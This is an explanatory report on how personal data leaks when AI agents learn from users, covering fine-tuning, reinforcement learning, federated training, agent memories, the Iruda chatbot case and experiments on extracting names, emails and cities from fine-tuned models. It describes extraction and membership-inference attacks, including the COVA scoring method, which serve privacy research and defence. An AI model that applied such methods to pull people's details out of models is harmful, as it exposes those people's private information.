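# How personal data leaks when AI agents learn from many users, and how it is protected

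## How AI agents learn from their users, and where personal data can escape

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to answer questions and take actions, such as looking up records, calling other software, sending messages and checking the results. Companies use agents to serve customers and write code, and they improve the agents with data from that use. Much of this data is personal. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT histories that users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated, and found personal information in 34.5% of them.

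An agent learns from its users when somebody adds text from their sessions to the model's training data or to the records the application saves for later. Talking to an agent does not by itself change its language model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these normally stay fixed while people use the model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a law firm's guide to AI memory, distinguishes between what a model learned in training, the text it receives during a conversation (its context), and what the application saves for later.

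This section uses one invented example for all the routes by which personal data can escape. Dana Whitlock writes to the AI support agent of an online pharmacy. She says that she has moved to 14 Alder Row in Milbrook, that her epilepsy medicine has gone to her old address, and that she has enough tablets for two more days. The agent finds the order, asks the courier's system to redirect the parcel, and tells her when it will arrive. The full record of the session, including her request, the agent's actions, their results and the agent's answer, is called a trajectory.

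### What counts as personal

Dana's message contains a lot of personally identifiable information (PII), which means details that identify a person alone or in combination. NIST, the US standards institute, has collected definitions of PII that cover medical, educational, financial and employment information as well as names, if someone can link it to an individual. Dana's epilepsy diagnosis counts as PII even though thousands of people share it.

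That is why deleting the name does not make the text anonymous. Without "Dana Whitlock" and "14 Alder Row", the text still describes a person with epilepsy who has just moved to Milbrook, which might be enough for a neighbour to identify them. Linking supposedly anonymous data back to a person is called re-identification, and it long predates language models. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. It also cites Paul Ohm's legal argument that a dataset which identifies nobody when it is released may do so later, as other information about the same people becomes public.

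Writing style and subject matter also reveal personal information. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which a user stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had a language model guess users' traits from the rest. The model still correctly inferred most users' country and gender, though it relied on stereotypes and misidentified half of the women as men. Each trait narrows the search for a user's identity, though country alone is far from enough to identify someone. A wrong guess can also cause harm if someone acts on it.

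### Retraining the model itself

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are requests paired with good answers. The training software gives the model Dana's message, compares the words the model predicts with the chosen answer, and shifts each weight slightly to make that answer more probable. If this happens often enough with the same text, the model may memorize it, which means that someone can get the model to reproduce it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that fine-tuning is more likely to cause memorization than the original training because the dataset is much smaller and the model often goes through it several times.

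Fin, the software company Intercom's customer-service agent, is a live product much like the pharmacy's. According to *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025), Intercom trains its models on conversations between Fin and its clients' customers, along with the date, the length of the answer and any help articles Fin retrieved. Before training, it removes direct and indirect identifiers of the person and any reference to the client company. Fin's current main model, Apex 2.0, belongs to a suite that the company says it trained on such de-identified data.

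In an arrangement like this, the pharmacy, rather than Dana, controls the opt-out, which is in the business client's settings. Opting out only stops Intercom from creating further training data. Some clients are excluded automatically, including those with a BAA, the contract that US health privacy law requires of many firms handling patients' data. Intercom also promises to keep treating the cleaned data as subject to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Truly anonymous data would fall outside that law, so Intercom is taking a cautious view of how well the cleaning anonymizes the data.

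Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses a score instead of the example answer used in supervised training. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that takes this score from the user's next message. The user's device sends each exchange to a server that hosts the model. A separate judging model reads the user's reply and votes several times on whether the agent's last action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the score. When the reply contains a real correction, the judging model also condenses it into a short hint, and the main model is trained to answer without the hint as it would have answered with it. These corrections can contain personal details, because people spell them out when an agent has misunderstood them. Suppose Dana had to write back, "No, Alder Row is the new address, and I can't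 miss a dose." The system would record a −1 and perhaps a hint containing the street name.

AI agents already learn from their users at scale. One example is the coding tool Grok Build, which was called Cursor until the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trained its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, the company collected billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from live use, turned users' reactions into rewards, adjusted the model's weights, tested the result for regressions and released it. A cycle took about five hours, so something a user types in the morning can be in the weights by the evening, which leaves the user little time to reconsider sharing it. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may store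 and train on prompts, code and editor actions when Privacy Mode is off, but does not train on them when it is on.

Central fine-tuning therefore leaves Dana's request in the operator's log, in a training set and, in a form nobody can read directly, in the weights. Staff with the right access can open the log and the training set, and anyone who uses the new model can probe the weights by asking it questions. The operator can delete the log and the training file, but the weights contain no separate record of Dana's request to delete. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of where agents keep their experience, observes that tracing or deleting a single record is much harder once training has spread it across the weights than when it sits in an external store. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), opting out stops only future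 collection of a user's data for training.

### Training without pooling the data

Suppose forty pharmacies want a better agent, but none will share its customers' messages. They can use federated learning, in which the data stay on each participant's device or server. Each pharmacy trains its own copy of the model and sends a central server only a model update (or gradient), the list of weight changes computed from its data. The server combines the updates and sends the result back to every pharmacy, and the next round begins.

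For large models even the update is unwieldy, so participants usually train a small add-on. In the scheme of *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), every site holds the same frozen table of weights, W⁰, and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

W = W⁰ + BA

If W⁰ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and B and A are eight numbers wide, a site sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the simplest version, the server averages the numbers the sites send.

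Dana's message never leaves her pharmacy, but the update her pharmacy sends depends on it. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) notes that keeping data local gives no formal guarantee against leakage from updates. Whoever runs the server can inspect each pharmacy's update, unless the participants use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum. The other thirty-nine pharmacies receive the combined weights every round. Dana's pharmacy can delete her message from its own disks, but it cannot remove its contribution from weights that have already been averaged.

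### Memories and skills

An agent with memory stores text or records from a session and retrieves them later, without changing the model's weights. It usually retrieves them by meaning. Software turns each note into a list of numbers that is close to the lists for related texts, then places the nearest notes in the model's context. Loomba and Leong give the example of a request for dinner ideas that brings up an old note about a gluten allergy. The agent might save "lives at 14 Alder Row, takes medicine for epilepsy" from Dana's session so that she would not have to explain again. If she was ordering for her son, the diagnosis would be wrong, and the pharmacy would now hold it under her name. California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, just like what the consumer said.

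An AI agent's designers decide who can read its memories. Copilot Memory, a feature of GitHub's coding assistant, stores two kinds. It uses a person's preferences, which may include direct quotations from them, only in that person's later sessions, although on business plans an administrator can view, export and delete these preferences. Facts about a repository (a shared store of code) are available to everyone who uses the feature there. Copilot creates these facts only from the activity of people with permission to change the code, and it checks each fact against the current code before using it. A pharmacy with one memory for all its customers would need a comparable rule to keep Dana's diagnosis out of the shared part, but it would have no code to check a diagnosis against.

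Memories are the easiest of these stores to clean because each entry has a known location and can be deleted. GitHub automatically deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. Users can also delete entries manually, but according to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud only downvotes it. To delete it permanently, the user has to go to the settings page.

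A skill is a reusable procedure that an agent writes from past sessions and applies to new tasks. After Dana's case and a few dozen like it, the pharmacy's agent might write: when medicine has gone to an old address, confirm the customer's identity, call the courier's redirect function, and mark the parcel urgent if the customer has less than three days' supply. This procedure contains no personal data. But the model that writes the skill works from whole trajectories, and it may include a worked example that still has "14 Alder Row, Milbrook" in the address field and "epilepsy" as the reason for urgency. Every agent that loads the skill then has those details in its context, whichever customer it is serving.

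The operator can edit such a file in seconds if it knows that the file came partly from Dana. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) traces single private facts through prompts, memories, skills and weights, and finds that deleting the source record leaves the material derived from it in place. Nobody can find all of that material without a record of which sessions contributed to which skill. Keeping conversations on the user's device does not solve this if summaries of them go into a shared library.

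### Who might receive the data

Dana's details can leak in different ways, depending on who ends up with them. Another user, with no special access, may get them by asking the retrained model the right question or by starting a session that draws on the same memory or skill. Another participant in federated training has more information, because it holds the model's weights and can compare them from one round to the next. The server operator may see logs, individual updates and requests to the memory store.

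Human reviewers can read users' transcripts without any attack taking place. OpenAI, for instance, lets a limited number of staff and contractors read users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and, for users who have not opted out, improve its models. Dana might mind this more than any trace of the conversation in the model's weights.

An agent has to send data to outside tools to do its job. A courier, for example, needs the user's new address but not their diagnosis, which the agent could mistakenly include in the delivery notes. Sometimes the agent's action reveals private information even when no text mentions it. Lin and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that remembers a medical restriction and chooses an appointment time because of it, although the booking service sees only the time.

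The agent itself can also leak data that it is allowed to read. Months later, it might mention epilepsy unprompted in a message to an account that Dana shares with her family. The agent had permission to read the record but used it in the wrong setting, so the data leaked without anyone breaking in or reading a log.

A safeguard that keeps personal data from one recipient may not keep it from another. Secure aggregation hides the pharmacy's update from the server operator, but it does not change the finished model's weights, so it does not limit what a customer can learn by questioning the model. Similarly, masking names in the training set does not stop a tool from receiving a user's address while the agent is in use.

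### Three ways to measure a leak

The simplest measure of leakage is the extraction rate, which is the share of records, or of attempts, for which an extraction attack succeeds. An extraction attack queries a model or agent to make it reveal training data or stored records, for example by supplying the first half of a training message to see whether the model completes it. Du and colleagues distinguish verbatim extraction, which requires an exact copy, from looser measures that accept a close match in wording or meaning, so rates are comparable only if they use the same rule. A successful extraction is strong evidence of a leak if the model could not have guessed the text, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the data is safe, since another prompt might have worked. The number of queries also matters, because if each has a 1% chance of producing a particular person's address, a hundred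 independent queries have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Even a low average rate, such as one record in a thousand, can obscure the harm to the people whose records are extracted.

Membership inference tests whether a given person's data were in the training set. The tester takes some texts that were in it and some that were not, and looks for a difference in the model's behaviour, typically that it assigns higher probability to the training texts. With equal numbers of each, random guessing is right half the time. The method can detect traces of training data that the model never outputs as text, and membership alone may be sensitive. For example, if a clinic fine-tuned a model only on its epilepsy patients, anyone who learned that Dana's record was in the training set would learn her diagnosis. Membership inference cannot recover what the record contained. It is also easy to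 test badly. Du and colleagues describe evaluations in which the two groups of texts came from different periods, so an attack could succeed by recognising a text's date without detecting whether the model was trained on it.

A planted test fact is a made-up detail about a made-up person, such as a nine-digit delivery code for Orla Fennimore, that exists nowhere else. The tester puts it into the training data or the memory and later tries to extract it. A random guess would match the code one time in a billion, so getting the code back shows that it came from the planted data. The tester can plant it once or a hundred times to measure the effect of repetition, and the method works on memories and skills as well as on weights. Its weakness is that an invented code is not much like a real message, so a model may retain it more or less readily than Dana's rambling complaint.

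None of these tests can prove that a system is safe. A guarantee requires differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the system's output. Tests of deletion need particular care because they can miss remaining copies of the data. If the operator deletes Orla's record and the agent stops giving out the code, the agent has stopped using that record, but the code may remain in a summary or skill that nobody thought to query.

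## Iruda, the Korean chatbot trained on private messages

Iruda (also written Lee Luda) was a chatbot that the South Korean startup Scatter Lab launched on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 and withdrew a month later. It had the persona of a 20-year-old student and was designed only to make conversation. Scatter Lab built it from private messages between people, and users soon reported seeing strangers' personal details in its replies.

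The messages came from two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love gave the app their conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, and got dating advice based on them. Choi reports in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that the company collected about 10 billion messages this way and advertised that number as a reason for its AI's quality.

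Iruda launched on 23 December, and by early January it had more than 320,000 users, 85% of them teenagers. The first complaints were about sexual harassment and homophobic remarks. Then users of Science of Love protested that their own conversations seemed to have leaked. Real names, bank account numbers and the names of account holders had reportedly appeared unmasked. These reports are anecdotal and don't show how often this happened. Scatter Lab apologised for not telling users specifically about the new use of their data, but maintained that it had anonymised the messages. It suspended the service in January, and Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on the 12th.

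### Two uses of the same messages

Scatter Lab used private chats in two ways. The first was to train Iruda, and accounts of the case often mention only this use. The second explains the leaks better.

The first use was training. *이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a set of slides from Hanyang University, describes Dialogue-BERT, a language model that Scatter Lab trained on conversations alone. A model of this type learns by filling in hidden words, and the 2020 version also learned to judge whether sentences were in the right order. Scatter Lab then trained the model, which did not write replies itself, to judge how well a reply fits a conversation.

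The replies came from the second use, a database of about 100 million real KakaoTalk sentences written by women in their twenties, to suit Iruda's persona. When a user sent a message, the software searched the database by meaning, much as an agent searches its memory. A second model ranked the sentences it found, and Iruda sent the top-ranked one. In Yoon's example of an earlier version of the matching, a user asks what to eat for dinner. The software finds a stored message with nearly the same question, scores the match 0.9, and returns the answer stored with it, which suggests black-bean noodles.

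That answer is harmless, but if a user asks Iruda where she lives, the best match might be a sentence in which a real woman once told her boyfriend the name of her building. Iruda would then send the user the woman's exact words. Because the database stores the sentence as ordinary text, it can leak without an extraction attack, even if the model has memorized nothing. The database was in effect an agent memory that the operator filled with some people's messages and used to answer every user.

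Removing duplicates from training data makes memorization less likely, but a reply database can leak a sentence that it holds only once. Scatter Lab removed duplicates, low-quality sentences, and sentences that did not suit the persona. However, a sentence containing one woman's address is usually unique, so removing duplicates would not remove it. Yoon notes that Scatter Lab tuned the ranking of replies with SSA labels, which are human ratings of whether a reply is sensible and specific. A name or place makes a sentence more specific, so the ranking may have favored such sentences, making leaks more likely.

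### What the masking missed

According to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, Scatter Lab said on 15 January 2021 that nothing in its database could identify a person, because it had de-identified the data and each entry was a separate sentence. The company also said that the trained model carried no risk, since it stored only numerical values.

Cutting conversations into single sentences gives some protection, because a reader cannot see who was talking or what came before. It doesn't help when the sentence itself contains a name and an account number. The claim about numerical values is wrong in general, because models can memorize training text. That error mattered little for Iruda's users, because the chatbot showed them sentences from the database.

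The commission found that Scatter Lab had made no attempt to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training, which contradicts part of the company's account. Whatever masking the company did must have come later, when it prepared sentences for other uses.

The best evidence of how well that masking worked comes from GitHub, the code-sharing site, where Scatter Lab had posted AI models together with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences. The sentences still contained 22 given names and 34 place names, or about four names or places per hundred sentences, as well as people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. Park (2021) records in *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석*, a Korean law-journal note on the case, that the place names were as specific as districts and neighbourhoods. (An English summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank,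 omits these details, but Korean press reports match Park's account.) A colleague might be able to recognise someone from a given name, a neighbourhood and the mention of a new boyfriend. The files were online from October 2019 to January 2021, and taking them down could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

Park, a lawyer, thinks it is very difficult in practice to find and remove all the personal information in free text. In chat messages, a simple rule can catch mobile phone numbers because they have a regular format, but bank account numbers vary in length, and people split them across lines. Names are even harder to find. The Korean given name Haneul is also the word for sky, and the sample messages in Yoon's slides run words together without spaces, so software cannot easily tell where a name begins. Later filters handle such cases better because they use trained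 models that take the surrounding words into account.

Even a good filter is inadequate for a database this large. If 1% of the 100 million sentences contained an identifier and the filter caught 99% of those, 10,000 would remain. Users had already had 70 million exchanges with Iruda by early January, according to Choi, so some of the remaining sentences would very probably have appeared in its replies.

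### Consent for one product, use in another

The commission announced its decision on 28 April 2021. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, this was the first time the commission had sanctioned an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information. The commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to train Iruda's model. It found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and imposed 103.3 million won (about $92,900). The total consisted of a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. This is about 170 won, or 15 US cents, per user.

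Much of the case depended on the phrase "new service development", which the privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love listed among the purposes for which Scatter Lab collected data. The company treated logging in as agreement to these policies. The commission held that this was not valid consent to the use of the data for Iruda, because nobody could have foreseen such a use from that phrase. Park's summary highlights the most important difference between the products, which is who sees the messages. A person who uploads a chat for dating advice expects software to analyse it, and might not object if the analysis also improved the advice given to others. They would have more reason to object if their sentences were sent to strangers.

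Posting the files on GitHub broke a separate rule. Korean law lets companies share pseudonymized data (data that identify nobody without additional information) for certain purposes, but they must not include information that someone could use to identify a person. The commission found that the names, places and relationships in the files could be used that way.

Other violations had little to do with AI. Jo reports that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, processed information about people's sex lives without the separate consent this requires, and failed to destroy the data of members who had left. The last failure also matters for training, because people who had closed their accounts could reasonably have assumed that the company no longer had their messages.

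Park has some sympathy for companies in this position. They often think of a new use years after collecting the data, when asking everybody again is hardly feasible, so they write a vague purpose into the policy at the start. If the purpose is too vague, the consent is invalid. Companies could pseudonymize the data instead, which in Park's reading Korean law allows for developing new services, but they cannot easily tell how thorough they have to be. Park suggests not punishing those that miss an identifier without intent or gross negligence. This is reasonable for companies that have made a serious effort, but it would not have helped Scatter Lab, which had not masked its training data at all. The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, acknowledged that experts had disagreed about the case.

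### The relaunch

In January 2021, Scatter Lab said it would discard Iruda's database and trained model once the investigations ended. It also promised a stronger consent procedure for new sign-ups and offered to delete the data of any app user who asked. Iruda 2.0 launched on the company's own platform on 27 October 2022, according to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

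The new version's model, Luda Gen 1, composes each reply itself instead of selecting one from a database. Yoon gives its size as 2.3 billion weights, compared with 130 million for the earlier model, and it can take in 30 turns of conversation, up from 15. Iruda could no longer leak personal data by sending out a stored sentence, but the model could memorize text from its training data and repeat it. The company could also no longer deal with a bad reply by deleting one sentence, and Yoon lists easier control of the replies as an advantage of the older design.

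The new design also doesn't settle whether users consented. According to Koo, the company's promise not to use data in future models covered only users who asked for deletion, so it could keep other users' data. Yoon's slides from January 2023 still present 10 billion KakaoTalk messages from Science of Love as the Luda team's solution to the shortage of conversation data. They do not specify which of these messages, if any, went into Luda Gen 1.

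### The damages suit

Users also sued. Kang reported in January 2021, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, that about 300 people would take part at first. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, one of their earliest steps was to ask the Seoul Eastern District Court to preserve as evidence the KakaoTalk database, which Scatter Lab had just promised to destroy. Deleting it would have protected the people in it from further leaks, but also removed the best proof of whose messages it contained.

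The court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025, more than four years later. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* summarises the reasoning. Scatter Lab argued that it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently, and that training the chatbot was "scientific research", for which Korean law requires no consent. The court rejected both arguments and found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. The first argument was hard to make after the commission's findings about the training data. The second matters more to other companies, because many could describe training a commercial model as research.

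The awards ranged from 100,000 won (about $73) to 400,000 won per person, and only people who sue can collect them. The smallest award was several hundred times the commission's fine per user. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reported in July that Scatter Lab had appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal.

### People who had never used the app

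The figure of 600,000 counts only the apps' users. Every conversation they uploaded included someone else, so Scatter Lab held messages from many more people. Dana, in the pharmacy example, chose to write to the company's agent, but a man whose girlfriend uploaded their chats to Science of Love made no such choice and may never have heard of the app. The Asia Business Daily listed the consent of users' partners among the main issues in the case. A clearer consent screen would not have solved this problem, since only the app's user would have seen it.

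A partner who had not uploaded the conversation could do little in practice. Korea's data protection law lets people request deletion of data about them, whether or not they have an account. But Scatter Lab addressed its deletion offer to users of the apps, and the partner would first have had to discover that someone had uploaded the conversation. The company would then have had to find the partner's messages without an account to search by, and it had split the conversations in its reply database into unconnected sentences. Removing names more thoroughly would have made the search harder. Claiming damages is difficult for the same reason, because the claimant has to show that the company used their messages.

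Scatter Lab could have kept only the uploader's half of each conversation. That would have protected the other person, except for anything the uploader said about them, but it would also have made the data much less useful, because a chatbot learns which reply suits a message by seeing the two together.

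## Experiments on models fine-tuned with personal conversations

Most current agents compose their own answers, as Iruda 2.0 did, so what they can leak from their training data depends on how much of it their weights retain. To measure this, researchers fine-tune models on known conversations, then try to extract the personal details.

### How a rare detail gets into the weights

Most words in a fine-tuning example change the weights little, because the model can already predict them from general patterns of language. But nothing about English makes the locker code 7302 more likely than 7303, so training can raise its probability only by linking those digits to the words around them. Training also pushes the correct word's score up most where the prediction was worst. If the model gives the correct word a probability of p, the push is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.9 for a digit given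 a one-in-ten chance but only 0.01 for a word predicted with 99% probability. Each further pass through the data repeats the push.

A planted test fact makes it possible to measure the result, using a quantity called exposure. Suppose a tester picks one of the 10,000 four-digit codes at random and adds "Orla Fennimore's locker code is 7302" to the pharmacy's training data. After training, the tester computes the probability that the model gives to each of the 10,000 possible endings and sorts them from most to least probable. Then:

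exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

If 7302 ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(1), or about 13.3 bits, which is the maximum. At rank 100 the exposure is about 6.6 bits, and at the last rank it is zero. Each additional bit halves the number of codes that someone working down the list would have to try. If the model was not trained on the sentence, the true code's rank is random, so its exposure averages about 1.4 bits and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking first.

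Exposure can reveal memorization that an extraction attack misses. For example, the model might give 7302 a probability of 2% and every other code about 0.01%. The exposure is then at its maximum, but a tester who samples one answer has only a 2% chance of seeing the code. However, measuring exposure requires the model's probabilities and a complete list of candidates, and such a list exists for codes but not for medical histories.

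Carlini and colleagues (2021) showed that outsiders could extract passages of training text from a language model by querying it, including some that appeared only once in the training data. Lukas and colleagues (2023) extracted names, email addresses and other personal details from fine-tuned models, and found that details repeated more often in the data leaked more.

### Asking a fine-tuned model about a named person

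Much of the early work on fine-tuned models used public collections of text, so the models might have seen the same personal details before fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the details. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model extend each one into a longer conversation. In one example, a patient asks about a pathology report after an appendix operation, then for nearby hospitals, and then for an email to the doctor. The agent's last answer contains the patient's invented name, date of birth, phone number and email address. The legal conversations include requests to draft court filings and letters to lawyers. On average, each invented person appears in 2.7 medical conversations or 2.5 legal ones.

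They fine-tuned all of the roughly seven billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Their attacker knows the target's name, can query the model, and can see the probabilities of possible next tokens, but doesn't have the weights or the original model. They varied what else the attacker knows, from nothing to the person's whole training record with the personal details removed. In between, they tried a short summary of the symptoms or legal dispute, a few keywords, the person's demographics, and a general idea of what the conversations look like. The attacker turns this knowledge into a prompt that ends with, for example, "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is", and collects likely continuations.

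Ordinary search methods extend the most probable beginnings and drop the rest, which can lose the right answer. "12/1" may look more likely than "12/3" even though the complete date 12/31 is more probable than 12/11. Furukawa and Oprea's method, COVA (coverage-aware decoding), keeps hundreds of unfinished candidates and compares them once they are complete. It then corrects for what the model would answer about anybody:

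score = log P(candidate | prompt about the person) − log P(candidate | general prompt)

Suppose a model fine-tuned on Dana's conversation gives Chicago a 4% probability as her city and Milbrook 0.5%. Without a name in the prompt, it gives Chicago 5% and Milbrook 0.01%. Chicago scores ln(0.04/0.05), or −0.2, while Milbrook scores ln(0.005/0.0001), or 3.9, and moves to the top of the ranking. COVA applies this correction to cities and birth dates but not to email addresses, which depend too much on the name for a prompt without one to be useful.

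The table gives the percentage of attempts on the medical data in which the attacker's fifty best guesses included the right answer.

| Detail | Name only: original model | Name only: fine-tuned | Redacted record: original model | Redacted record: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Email address | 7.9 | 15.9 | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| Date of birth | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

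The original model never saw these conversations, so it succeeds only by guessing common cities and typical email addresses, and only the increase over its success rate comes from fine-tuning. For an attacker with just a name, the increase is about eight percentage points for email addresses and five for cities. Birth dates were much safer. An attacker with just a name did no better than chance, since fifty random dates from a seventy-year span would include the right one about 0.2% of the time. Fifty guesses is generous, though an attacker can check an email address by writing to it. With five guesses and the redacted record, fine-tuning raised the success rate for email addresses from 0.7% to 7.4%.

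Earlier tests probably underestimated this kind of leak because they used weaker search methods. Given only a name, the better of two standard methods found 8.6% of cities and 10.1% of email addresses in the same fine-tuned model. The effect of fine-tuning also grew with model size. When the attacker had a summary of the symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning changed the success rate for email addresses by −0.6 percentage points in a model with 3 billion weights, +4.8 in one with 7 billion and +13.8 in one with 14 billion. Repeating a detail had no consistent effect, but no detail occurred more than about ten times, whereas earlier studies had tested up to a hundred repetitions.

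Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, through Google's programming interface. The interface reveals only the twenty most probable next tokens, so they had to leave out COVA's correction. Even so, fine-tuning raised the success rate of an attacker with only a name and fifty guesses from 5.5% to 13.2% for email addresses and from 2.9% to 8.1% for cities. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own customers' conversations therefore runs a similar risk if outsiders can see token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show. The rates are a weaker guide to the risk for a model trained on millions of users, because Gemini went through this small dataset five times, while a developer with far more data may use each conversation only once. But that developer's model is probably also much larger, and larger models leaked more in these experiments.

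They tested only one defence, which used Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, to mask personal details before training. Presidio caught every email address but missed roughly four in ten locations. Masking also made the agent less useful, because the model learned to write placeholders where a user needed a real name or date. The model's answers were free of placeholders in only 64% of the medical exchanges that called for personal details, and 85% of the legal ones. Furukawa and Oprea did not report how well COVA worked against the models trained on masked data.

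### Details that appear only in the user's message

Furukawa and Oprea made sure the personal details appeared in the agent's answers, because standard fine-tuning measures the model's errors only on those answers. But people mostly reveal such details in their own messages, as Dana did. These messages can still influence the weights, since the model reads them while it learns to predict the answer. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of this input a model retains.

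They fine-tuned models for three tasks. The first was to classify about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages. The other two used real patients' records from a Munich university hospital. In one, the model had to extract facts about tumours from 2,553 pathology reports, and in the other it had to write follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge summaries. The team did all this inside the hospital's systems and released none of the models trained on patients' records.

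Their main probe gives the model the 50 tokens just before a person's name in a record and checks whether it continues with that name. An easier version adds the name's first letter. The team looked at the most probable continuation and 32 random ones. They also counted any name the model produced that occurs anywhere in the dataset, even if it belongs to a different patient, a much looser measure they call cross-memorization.

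The evidence of leakage from the discharge summaries is weaker than some of the counts suggest. The main model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave one correct name in its most probable continuations before fine-tuning and about one on average afterwards. With the first letter as a hint, correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to an average of 46 over five training runs, but the number of different names stayed at about 15. The looser count runs into the thousands, though the original model also scored 1,940 without having seen the summaries, presumably because many patients have common German names. When the team presented the task as data recovery, the fine-tuned model produced 17,725 different names from the dataset and the original model produced 17,282.

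Szep and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the true names in the records much more probable. The model may have memorized the names, or it may have learned only that a German surname tends to come at that point in a hospital document, which would make other surnames more probable too. Ranking the true name against comparable names, as the exposure measure does with codes, would help distinguish these explanations.

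How often a name appeared in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the team made each weight adjustment about ten times larger. Headers have no bearing on a follow-up plan, and the team suspects that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition. If so, removing duplicates would leave many names at risk.

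Language made a modest difference. In models trained on all seven languages at once, the extraction rate was two to four percentage points higher for English and Spanish than for German, Italian and Swedish, though this comparison used the synthetic documents. The effect of the task is harder to judge because the datasets also differed in size and in how many names they contained. The models leaked most after learning to classify financial documents and least after learning to extract facts from pathology reports. In a more controlled comparison on the pathology reports, forcing the model to answer in a fixed format made almost no difference to leakage.

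Larger models produced more correct names even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often raised the number of correct names in models with up to 4 billion weights, but not consistently in those with 8 to 12 billion. This differs from Furukawa and Oprea's results, but they trained all the weights and put the personal details in the answers, while Szep and colleagues trained small add-ons and kept the details in the inputs. Neither study establishes what happens in commercial models, which can be far larger.

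No method removed every name. The most effective defence for the 8-billion-weight model was a second round of training that used pairs of original and masked passages to train it to favour the masked versions. This cut the number of correct names in random continuations from 226 to 14. For the smallest model, differential privacy reduced the looser count most.

### What reinforcement learning retains

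Reinforcement learning gives the model much less text to copy. A score with three possible values, like the one in OpenClaw-RL, carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, per answer, whereas Orla's locker code takes about 13.3 bits to specify. The model also writes the answers itself, so training does not push it towards a fixed text. It still reads the user's prompt, however.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) at Google tested whether Gemini models memorize Python programs, some of which contained invented file paths with people's names. When they fine-tuned a small Gemini model directly on a set of these programs, it memorized 17.6% of them. When they used the programs only to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, the final model memorized 0.9% of them. It memorized less than 0.5% of the prompts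 used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes, and the rate stayed below 1% for the larger Gemini Pro.

However, reinforcement learning did not reliably erase what a model had memorized earlier. Of 319 programs memorized in fine-tuning, 43% to 47% remained memorized afterwards. The team also trained two open models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a simpler method that uses no reward model. These models memorized 18% and 20% of the programs, so the method a company chooses for learning from users' preferences can considerably affect the risk.

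The reward model may retain more about users than the final model does. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models memorized patterns tied to users with at most a secondary education. Most of these users had joined one of the datasets in a separate recruitment wave. The researchers did not test whether anyone could extract those users' messages.

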